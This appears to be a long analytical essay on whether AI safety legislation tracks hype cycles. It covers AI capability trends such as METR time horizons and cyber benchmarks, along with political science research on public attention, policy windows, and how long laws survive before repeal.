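Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures posted by a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply that b was about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

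A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The people METR hires start each task with as little context as a new employee, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR had warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured on its older tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

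The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

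Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models had still improved on such work, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

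Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes this objection most forcefully. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own. He thinks the gap is growing. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement: the company estimated in November 2026 that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam makes a good case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in an office, but his evidence doesn't suggest that progress is stalling.

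### August 2024

Gartner placed generative AI past its peak of expectations in August 2024, saying that companies were turning from excitement about the models to profitable uses. The Economist reported the same month that shares in the Western companies leading the AI boom had fallen 15% from their July peak, and that AI use among US firms had slipped from 5.4% to 4.8%.

Nearly every measure rose over the following year. The four companies' capital spending grew by about 70% from 2024 to 2025, and OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled during 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 200 million in August 2024 to 700 million a year later. The Census Bureau's figure for business use of AI almost doubled.

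AI capabilities began improving faster almost at once. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later found that several measures of capability clearly began rising faster around the time such models appeared, though the acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In a 2025 forum post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

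Gartner's claim was about expectations, and it may have been right that many corporate buyers had become less hopeful. But "past the peak" would have been wrong as a forecast of spending, use or capability.

### August 2025

The second declaration followed the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Many people had expected a leap, and some users disliked the new model so much that OpenAI restored an older one within days. Researchers linked to MIT then reported that 95% of organizations had seen no measurable return from generative AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that investors were overexcited. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 3.5% of its market value on August 19. People also shared a chart of Census Bureau data that showed AI use at large firms falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer.

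People who followed capability closely were disappointed too. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, a modest improvement on the 1 hour 50 minutes of the previous leader, Grok 4. A commenter replying to tdo took the 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027, a scenario in which progress keeps speeding up. The commenter could not see any model reaching eight times that figure by the end of the year. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. He concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps.

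The commenter was right about the end of the year. Even Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about an hour. But progress had not stalled. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In January Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison rough.

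Investors regained confidence even sooner. In October 2025 OpenAI employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, and Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from more than $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion the following autumn. This growth is compatible with the MIT finding, because companies may keep paying for a tool that has not yet improved their profits, though they may cancel it later.

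### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, less than a year after Gartner had put generative AI in the trough, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, to help them secure their own software. Some people suspected the announcement was marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one early reader who thought it "smells overhyped".

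Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence two months later. It separates finding a weakness in software from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the weakness. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both models already scored near the maximum.

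The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Twenty-one organizations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organizations may have found more because they were searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, which had already been heavily audited and scanned with other AI tools. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the main improvement was probably in ruling out false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

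Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, also found a jump in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation describes significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field that was "already rapidly improving". Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

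Anyone following the trend would have expected a model this good at exploits by about November 2026, but it came in April. Whether that counts as a capability surprise depends on whether policymakers knew the trend. Most do not read cybersecurity benchmarks, and a legislator who concluded from Gartner's chart that generative AI was fading would have been much more surprised than one who followed AISI. The model's early arrival is good evidence that capability can jump while business expectations are low. It is weaker evidence for premise 5 as a whole, because investment was at a record high and governments were still paying attention.

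### Naming the stage at the time

People have sometimes predicted a downturn. At the main American AI conference in 1984, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two leading researchers, warned that enthusiasm for expert systems was out of control and that an "AI winter" would follow. The market for Lisp machines collapsed three years later. Their prediction was correct, but a legislature that had treated 1984 as the peak would have acted in the middle of the boom.

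To do better, a forecaster has to choose one measure in advance and define how large a fall counts as a peak and how long it must last. If a 10% drop in business adoption were enough, the fall from 5.4% to 4.8% in 2024 (11%) and the fall at large firms in 2025 (about 14%) would both have counted as peaks. A stricter rule, requiring a 20% fall that lasts a year, would have excluded both dips, but forecasters could use it to confirm a real peak only a year or more after it had passed. That is too late to schedule a vote at the peak, although a legislature could still learn that it had missed the chance.

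The forecaster would also need past cases to test the rule on, and AI has had only two completed collapses. Cases from other technologies would help if they followed a common pattern, but most don't complete the cycle. Since laws may depend more on attention or fear than on business expectations, a forecaster advising legislators should track attention and fear, for which the data are thinnest.

In December 2026 nobody could say with much confidence which stage of the cycle AI was in. OpenAI's revenue was flat, Anthropic's shares were well above their offer price, and the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every few months. The first half of premise 2 is partly true, since AI has had peaks and collapses, but the evidence so far is against the second half.

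### Whether AI is a bubble

The best argument that AI is a bubble is that so much has to go right for the spending to pay off. Landymore reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue that The Next Web put at $10 billion. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and that it has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round even after cutting the amount and its valuation. Competition may keep prices low however good the models become, which would give users most of the benefit and investors little. Share prices already depend on limited information. On December 4, after the report about OpenAI, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%, although a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also worried investors.

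However, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew about two and a half times in eleven months, which is unusual when demand is weak. OpenAI is losing ground to rivals, so its two flat months may only mean that customers have switched to them. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending. The expert-systems boom ended partly because the products were brittle and costly to maintain, whereas current models keep improving on most tests, including OpenAI's measure of its own staff's work.

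Both cases are reasonable, though the case for a bubble is stronger for particular companies than for AI as a whole. Neither shows what would happen to AI capabilities. A crash wouldn't make existing models worse, but it would slow the next ones if developers raised less money, ordered fewer chips and trained smaller models. That would take time because companies would keep using the data centers they had already built. A developer that needs to raise money every few months would have to cut back much sooner than one with large reserves.

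AI's own contribution to research might offset some of the loss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a long shortage of money would eventually slow them too.

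AI investment has not collapsed since 2022, so nobody has seen how current methods develop during a collapse. If one happened, a capability surprise would be most likely in the first year or two, while developers were still using equipment bought before the crash.

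## When public attention produces rules

Premise 3 is that safety rules pass mainly near peaks. The best evidence comes from political scientists, who have studied for decades whether governments act on a problem while the public is paying attention to it. They have found a real but loose connection. In some of the best-known cases, however, the public turned against a technology about two decades after the excitement, so a legislature that watched only for excitement would have missed the later peak in opposition.

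### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Downs (1972) wrote *Up and Down with Ecology* when concern about the environment had risen much faster than the environment had changed. He thought that Americans' attention to most major domestic problems went through the same five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

In the first, pre-problem stage, a bad situation exists and may alarm some experts, but the public has not noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually at their worst then. In the second stage, dramatic events such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967 alarm the public, which is also confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually learn that a solution would cost a great deal and that many of them benefit from the cause. For example, drivers create smog but don't want to give up their cars. In the fourth, people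 become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem usually draws their attention away. In the fifth, the problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but still more than before its discovery. Downs made a separate claim that the institutions created in the meantime "almost always persist" afterwards.

Downs's cycle tracks public concern about a harm, whereas Gartner's hype cycle tracks hopes for a product after a breakthrough. Both include a quick rise and a disappointment, but in Downs's cycle the disappointment is with the remedy and can set in however well the technology works. His cycle also doesn't end in a recovery, because it doesn't follow a maturing product. A technology can be at different stages of the two cycles at once. For example, cars had been in ordinary use for decades when smog became a national issue.

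Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, usually those that harm a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting enough to hold attention for long. AI fits the second condition well. It fits the first poorly if the danger is a catastrophe that would harm nearly everyone, although until one happens, most people have no direct experience of the harm to keep them interested.

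Downs doesn't make clear whether the third stage, when people discover the cost, comes before or after the government acts. For a legislator, this is the most important gap in the model. If people discover the cost first, interest may fade before any law passes. If they discover it only when an agency tries to enforce the law, the law will already have officials and beneficiaries to defend it.

### Changes in federal organizations

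Downs relied on his own impressions of American politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in government records. It coded 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982, counting new bodies, replacements of old ones and abolitions. Such changes often require a law, so they are a reasonable sign that the government was acting on a subject. But they exclude rules that existing agencies issue without reorganizing.

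Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked during the New Deal in the 1930s, defense in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. Some peaks were much sharper than others. An even spread would put 20% of an area's changes in each of the five decades. The environment and natural resources both peaked in the 1970s, but that decade had 67% of the changes for the environment and only 29% for natural resources, which had another 26% in the 1930s.

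In 75% of policy areas, the peak decade for new bodies was also the peak for changes of all kinds. Housing was an exception. It gained the most new bodies in the 1930s, but total changes peaked in the 1940s, when the government was largely replacing what the New Deal had set up. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. One reason Peters and Hogwood give for such waves of replacement is that governments make mistakes when they do a lot in a short time, and have to correct them later. This supports the warning about hasty rules, although replacing a body is often a way of continuing its work.

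Peters and Hogwood measured public concern using 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They could compare concern with activity in 12 policy areas. Activity peaked in the same decade as concern in seven areas, the following decade in four, and the preceding decade in one. If the two peaks were unrelated, only two or three areas would be expected to match. The relationship was weaker for the creation of new bodies, which peaked in the same decade as concern in five areas, the following decade in four, and the preceding decade in three.

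Comparing concern and agency creation by decade is too coarse for planning a vote. An agency created in 1979 would count as a match for concern that peaked in 1971, even though an American president could take office and leave in those eight years. Some of the poll data are also weak. During World War II, Gallup often asked people to name the most important problem "other than winning the war", so Peters and Hogwood had to infer that defense was the public's main concern in the 1940s.

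Downs had also predicted that a problem would receive more attention after its peak than before it. Peters and Hogwood could test this only for areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, because the others lacked data on one side of the peak. They named five such areas and found that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. But one of the five, education, peaked in the 1970s according to their own counts, and they left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s. Their "1930s" also covers less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. Dividing their counts by the years covered gives a more mixed result:

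| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. The large increase in defense was probably due more to the Cold War than to attention. So governments often stay busier with a subject after a surge of activity, but the 66% figure overstates how regularly this happened.

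### Policy windows

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why some surges of concern lead to laws and others don't. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes it. Kingdon separated policymaking into three "streams" that usually run independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window opens when all three come together, and advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to use it.

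A policy window requires a recognized problem, a workable proposal, and politicians with a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. The proposal usually has to exist already, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). This is a good reason to draft bills in advance, as the Center for AI Policy did.

Windows can close for reasons that have little to do with public interest. According to a summary of Kingdon's work from the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a window may close because people think the problem has been fixed, a key official leaves, or supporters fail to agree on a single proposal. The last is a risk when Congress has three bills on the same subject.

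A later model by Herweg and colleagues, which Signé describes, divides the window in two. A proposal emerges during the agenda window and passes or fails during the decision window, when vetoes and party numbers matter most. In September 2026, AI safety was on Congress's agenda, but the election calendar helped keep the decision window shut, and more public attention would not necessarily have opened it.

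Even a disaster may not lead to new rules. Signé reports research by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a crisis or accident depends on existing conditions, including whether organized groups are ready to respond. The effect also depends on how clear the cause and the harm are. An AI failure whose cause engineers dispute for months might help a bill less than a smaller failure that everyone understands.

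### Sudden changes after long calm

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium gives more weight to the resistance that attention has to overcome. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), a government can't debate everything at once, so small communities of officials, specialists and interested companies handle most subjects out of public view. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly when one interest dominates the community and the public accepts a simple, favorable image of its work. Policy then changes slowly because the people in charge can absorb or deflect most pressure.

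A policy monopoly can break down when its image is disputed. Congress, the president and other agencies begin to see the subject as their business, and each new participant draws in others. Critics who fail in Congress can also try the states or the courts. Once this process is under way, a small event can have a large effect. According to the theory, change therefore requires a contested image, a venue open to critics, and enough pressure to overcome the rules that protect existing policy.

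Baumgartner and colleagues examined annual changes in 60 categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003. They found more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve would predict, and fewer moderate ones. They also report that this pattern is stronger in laws and budgets than in hearings, bill introductions and newspaper coverage. Legislatures evidently don't respond in proportion to attention. A moderate rise in attention may produce nothing, while a slightly larger one may produce a major law.

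The theory's main assumption about attention has some direct support from Denmark. Baekgaard, Larsen and Mortensen (2019), in *Negative feedback, political attention, and public policy*, surveyed local politicians in more than 90 municipalities about seven policy issues over three years. The politicians usually wanted less spending in areas where spending had been high, and more where it had been low. This self-correction weakened as an issue rose on the local agenda, and disappeared when attention was high. The survey measured spending preferences rather than votes on safety rules, but it suggests that attention weakens the habits that normally keep policy stable.

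American crime policy in the 1960s illustrates the whole process. Press coverage of crime, congressional hearings, and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem began to move together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell whether press coverage, hearings, or public concern was the primary cause, because each reinforced the others.

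They expect sudden change in some area of policy almost all the time, but they acknowledge that they can't predict which area will be next or when. This seriously limits the theory's usefulness for timing a law.

### A test on state climate policies

American states provide more cases than the federal government. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018), in *The importance of salience*, counted how many of nine climate policies each state adopted each year from 2004 to 2010. They measured attention by how often people in the state searched Google for "global warming", "climate change", "acid rain" and "pollution". They measured perceived danger with surveys that asked whether climate change was a serious problem. Their model also accounted for income, ideology, party control, environmental groups and the policies of neighboring states.

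Attention made a large difference. The model predicted about 1.5 more policies a year in New York, the state with the most searching, than in Delaware, the state with the least. The average state adopted only 0.53 a year. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of perceived danger added less than half a policy. Membership in the Sierra Club, an environmental group, mattered at least as much as searching, adding almost two policies between the lowest state and the highest. Telling a pollster that a problem is serious takes little effort, and legislators may respond more to people who look into it or join a group.

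Party control could block the effect. States with Republican-majority legislatures were less likely to adopt climate policies. Climate was also an unusually simple case, because most people worried about it wanted the same kind of policy. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe point out that people who pay close attention to immigration may want opposite things. AI may be closer to immigration in this respect, since some of the people who follow it most closely want the government to speed it up.

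The study's main weakness as support for premise 3 is that it compares states more than it compares years. Differences between states account for about 62% of the variation in policies and about 70% of the variation in searches. New York adopts more policies than Delaware, but this doesn't show that it adopts more in a year of high attention than in a quiet one. Utah provides a little evidence of change over time. It adopted no climate policies early in the period, then began adopting them as wildfires grew from about 76,000 acres in 2004 to 629,000 in 2007 and searches increased. But this is one state, and Bromley-Trujillo and Poe say their model can't establish causes.

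### Hope and alarm

A search for "nuclear power" counts as attention whether the person hopes for cheap electricity or worries about radiation, but the difference matters a great deal for safety rules. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their best-known book, Baumgartner and Jones distinguish a "wave of enthusiasm" from a "wave of criticism", either of which can bring an issue to national attention. During a wave of enthusiasm for a new technology, sympathetic officials help the industry build institutions that favor it. These institutions can last for decades, though a later wave of criticism may break them up.

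Nuclear power is their main example. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades and billions of dollars later, they thought it was dangerous. Pesticides had a similar history. In 1957 the government began spraying almost the whole South to eradicate the fire ant, and twenty years later the public associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. Smoking went from glamorous to dirty and unhealthy over about three decades, although cigarettes were not a new technology in the 1950s.

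If these cases are typical, the peak of the hype cycle is a bad time to expect safety rules, because legislators who share the public's excitement are more likely to promote the technology. A better time is when the public becomes alarmed, which may happen when business expectations are low or when the technology has become ordinary. But Baumgartner and Jones studied only eight issues, and because their book is about how powerful industries can lose, they had reason to choose industries that eventually did. Their sample would leave out technologies that never attracted much criticism.

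For alarm to produce rules, people may also need to believe that the government can solve the problem. In Downs's second stage, they feel both alarm and this confidence. Without the confidence, they might see little point in demanding a law, which would help explain why concern measured in surveys had a fairly small effect on state climate policy.

Hope and alarm can also rise together when one capability causes both, as happened after ChatGPT appeared. An AI model that is very good at finding software flaws is valuable to the companies that use it and dangerous in an attacker's hands. Safety rules might then pass near a peak of expectations, as premise 3 requires, but a legislator would still do better to time them by public alarm than by expectations. Hope and alarm could diverge again if business customers lost interest while the danger kept growing.

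Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress, which found that public attention to AI as a whole led policymakers' attention to it. When Schiff separated the topics, the public led on AI's economic effects but had no such influence on its ethical implications. Policymakers were paying more attention to ethics too, but apparently for other reasons. Safety doesn't fit clearly into either topic, so it is unclear whether public alarm about it would carry over to Congress.

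### Quiet laws and failed peaks

Laws probably also cause some of the attention that accompanies them. A bill gives journalists something to report, and a new agency holds hearings and publishes findings. PoliSciData's *Passing Law Boosts Policy Focus Despite Uncertainty* summarizes a 2018 study by Josh Ryan, who found that Congress paid more attention to a policy area after passing a law on it, especially an important one. Ryan measured legislators' attention, so the result may not apply to the public. But it is a reason not to assume that attention caused legislation when the two peak together.

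Bromley-Trujillo and Poe tried to rule out reverse causation by using the previous year's searches to predict policies. The effect fell from 1.5 extra policies to 1, which they took as evidence that attention comes first. They also argue that few people follow state legislatures closely enough for a new law to prompt many searches. The first argument is less convincing than the second because most of the variation in searching is between states. A state with many searches one year probably had many the next, so the previous year's searches would predict policies fairly well whether attention or policy came first.

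Premise 3 also has to account for rules that pass when few people are watching. In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, specialist communities make small changes all the time, and many technical rules need no more than that. In the 15 policy areas Peters and Hogwood named, only 44% of new federal bodies appeared in the busiest decade for their area. The share that appeared in the decade of greatest public concern can't be higher than that, so at least 56% appeared outside the decade of greatest concern. Many of these may have been minor, and a few could have come just before or after that decade, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the word "mainly".

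Peaks of attention that produce no law are harder to count, because researchers usually start from laws and look back for the attention that preceded them. Cairney and Zahariadis say that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them. Gun control, climate change and immigration have each become prominent in the United States many times with little or no federal response. AI is another example, since Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

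Bromley-Trujillo and Poe's study includes failures, since it has an entry for every state in every year. The average is 0.53 policies per entry, so at least 47% of the entries must be zeros. A similar count for safety rules would have to identify surges of alarm about a technology without knowing what happened next, then record how many led to a rule within a year or two. Peters and Hogwood's data can't supply that count, because their 2,071 events exclude any surge of concern that changed no federal organization.

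## How long laws last after attention fades

According to premise 4, troughs undo the rules that legislatures passed at peaks. Downs expected nearly the opposite, that the institutions governments create during a surge of concern would usually outlive it. Nobody seems to have counted how many technology rules legislatures have repealed during troughs, but political scientists have tracked large numbers of American laws, programs and executive orders for years after their adoption. Their results on formal repeal mostly support Downs. Repeal follows changes in party control more closely than a loss of public interest.

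### The repeal hazard

Most of these researchers use survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness and whether a treatment helps. The method works for any event that may or may not have happened yet. *Using Event History Analysis in Historical Research* (McCammon, 1998) illustrates it with the passage of laws to protect women workers.

In research on repeal, the basic quantity is the repeal hazard, the chance that a legislature will repeal a law still in force, in whole or in part, during the next period. Suppose Congress passes 100 laws, and a researcher checks on them at the end of each of the next three Congresses, which last two years each:

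| Congress after passage | Laws in force at the start | Laws repealed | Repeal hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| Second | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |
| Third | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |

The hazard in the second Congress is 12 divided by 96, because four of the original laws had already been repealed. A law's chance of surviving all three Congresses is 0.96 × 0.875 × 0.952, or 80%, which matches the 80 laws left at the end. Averaging only the lifetimes of the repealed laws would have given about three years, even though most of the laws were still in force. Survival analysis avoids this mistake by counting each surviving law for as long as the researcher has observed it and treating its full lifetime as unknown.

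Political conditions usually enter the calculation as multipliers, so a condition that lowers the hazard by 25% reduces a 12% hazard to 9%.

The average hazard of repeal can fall over time even if no individual law becomes safer with age. Suppose half of all laws are fragile, with a 20% hazard in each Congress, and half are sturdy, with a 2% hazard. The average hazard starts at 11%. After five Congresses, it is about 7% among the surviving laws, because most of the fragile ones have been repealed.

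### Landmark laws from 1951 to 2006

Political scientist Jordan Ragusa applied survival analysis to the landmark laws that Congress enacted between 1951 and 2006, and summarized the results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). He used David Mayhew's list of laws and searched a legal database for later repeals of their provisions. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years (five Congresses) after enactment, then fell steadily. One likely reason for the delay is that the members who passed a law leave office gradually, so it takes several elections to assemble a majority against it.

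Later periods of divided government, when different parties controlled the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress, lowered the hazard of repeal by 25%. The hazard was 20% lower if the party that had passed the law still controlled at least one chamber. Multiplied together, these effects would leave a law with 60% of the hazard it would otherwise have. For example, a hazard of 10% in every Congress would fall to 6%, raising the law's chance of surviving five Congresses from 59% to 73%.

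Ragusa's model also included public attention, measured by the share of Americans who told Gallup that an issue was the country's most important problem. He listed health care's low ranking in 2010 among the obstacles to repealing the Affordable Care Act, which passed that year. This is the reverse of premise 4, in which a law becomes vulnerable because people stop caring about its subject. He warned, however, that the Gallup question measured opinion on the issue imperfectly.

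If an AI law passed in December 2026 followed a similar pattern, it would be at greatest risk around 2036. At the pace Gartner describes, a technology at its peak in 2026 would be through its trough by about 2031, so the law might survive the trough and still have its riskiest years ahead. If AI moved as slowly as the energy technologies that Dedehayir and Steinert studied, the trough would overlap more with those years.

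### The health care law as a test

Ragusa used the model to estimate the chance that Congress would repeal at least part of the Affordable Care Act. If Republicans won only the House in the 2010 elections, the chance in the next Congress was 52%. If they won both chambers, it was 59%. If they controlled Congress and the presidency after 2012, the chance in the following Congress was 69%.

These figures are high for a law that Ragusa expected to survive, because his LegBranch post counts a law as repealed once Congress repeals at least one provision. He guessed that the health care law had 1,300 provisions. If provisions stood or fell independently, a 52% chance of losing at least one would mean that each had only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being repealed. At that rate, a law with 20 provisions would have about a 1% chance of losing any. Real provisions aren't independent, but the comparison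 shows how strongly a law's length affects this measure.

Republicans won the House, as in the first scenario. In April 2011 Congress repealed a requirement for businesses to report more of their purchases to the tax authorities. Ragusa had noted in 2010 that there was already talk of Democrats favoring this repeal. In January 2013, just before its term ended, Congress also repealed a planned long-term care insurance program. So the event he forecast happened, although one case can't show whether 52% was the right figure.

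The larger attack came after the 2016 election, when Republicans, who had already held more than fifty symbolic votes against the law, won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. They still failed to repeal most of it in 2017, but they reduced the penalty for going without insurance to $0. In the next two years Congress repealed an unused cost-control board and three of the law's taxes. These losses came near the end of the law's first decade, roughly when Ragusa's curve would put the greatest risk. But Scheffler (2024) counts over 70 attempts at repeal in Congress and more than 2,000 legal challenges in those ten years, and the law survived them with many of its main provisions intact. Congress also increased the law's insurance subsidies for a time.

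Under Ragusa's definition, Congress had repealed the law by April 2011, but most people would say it never did. His hazard rate is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an entire AI law will be repealed. It may also miss serious damage to a law. An amendment reduced the penalty to $0, which left the duty to buy insurance in the statute with no federal penalty to enforce it. A count of repeals would leave out this kind of change.

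### Why repeal is difficult

Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, gives three reasons why repealing a law is harder for Congress than passing one. First, supporters of a new bill can adjust it and trade favors until they have a majority, whereas a plain repeal only offers members a return to the earlier policy. Second, laws create groups that benefit from them and will fight to keep them. Third, the party that passed a law treats it as part of its reputation and resists repeal even when the law is defective.

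He and Nathaniel Birkhead checked the general claim by sorting 60 years of bills into repeals, amendments, reauthorizations, appropriations and new laws. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, after allowing for other features of the bills.

The second reason may give less protection to a safety rule than to a health care program. Millions of people would notice if they lost their insurance. A rule that makes an AI disaster less likely might benefit everyone slightly, but nobody can point to the disaster they were spared. A few companies pay most of the costs and know exactly what they are, so they have a stronger motive to organize than the public does. A safety law could create some defenders, such as licensed auditors, or developers that have already paid to comply and don't want cheaper rivals. But Congress can't count on them, because a large developer might prefer to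 get the money back.

Beneficiaries also failed to protect much of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidized clean energy. Ragusa thought this law and the CHIPS Act, which subsidized computer chip factories, both had a good chance of surviving the Congress that began in 2025. Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the energy tax credits "prematurely", because companies in their districts received them. The chip subsidies survived, but in July 2025 Congress set earlier end dates for the tax credits for electric cars, home energy improvements, and wind and solar power. The energy law was less than three years old, well short of the ten-year peak in Ragusa's earlier study.

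### Party control and major repeals

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per Congress. These were much larger events than the loss of one provision, and included the end of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and the repeal of several New Deal statutes in the 1990s.

The repeals came in bursts. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), a summary for general readers, reports that the best predictors of repeal were the majority party's unity and a long period out of power beforehand. Each strengthened the other's effect. Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades in which Democrats had usually controlled Congress. For that Congress, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in the party's unity would have roughly tripled the probability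 of repeal (a 208% increase). For a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

The Republican Congresses of the late 1990s also show that old laws can be repealed. They ended the 1933 Glass-Steagall separation of banking, a 1935 welfare program and a 1974 national speed limit. Ragusa says that the probability of repeal drops dramatically after the first decade, but even a small remaining risk adds up over sixty years.

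Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. The wartime cases come closest to premise 4, since those laws lost their purpose when the emergency ended. An AI law that Congress justified entirely by one incident or one rival country might face the same argument for repeal once that danger seemed to have passed. A law with a more general purpose would be less vulnerable to that argument.

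Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix bad policy. If party control determines which laws are repealed, a badly made law may stay in force with its mistakes uncorrected. People who warn against legislating in a hurry may therefore be wrong to expect a rushed law's mistakes to lead to its repeal.

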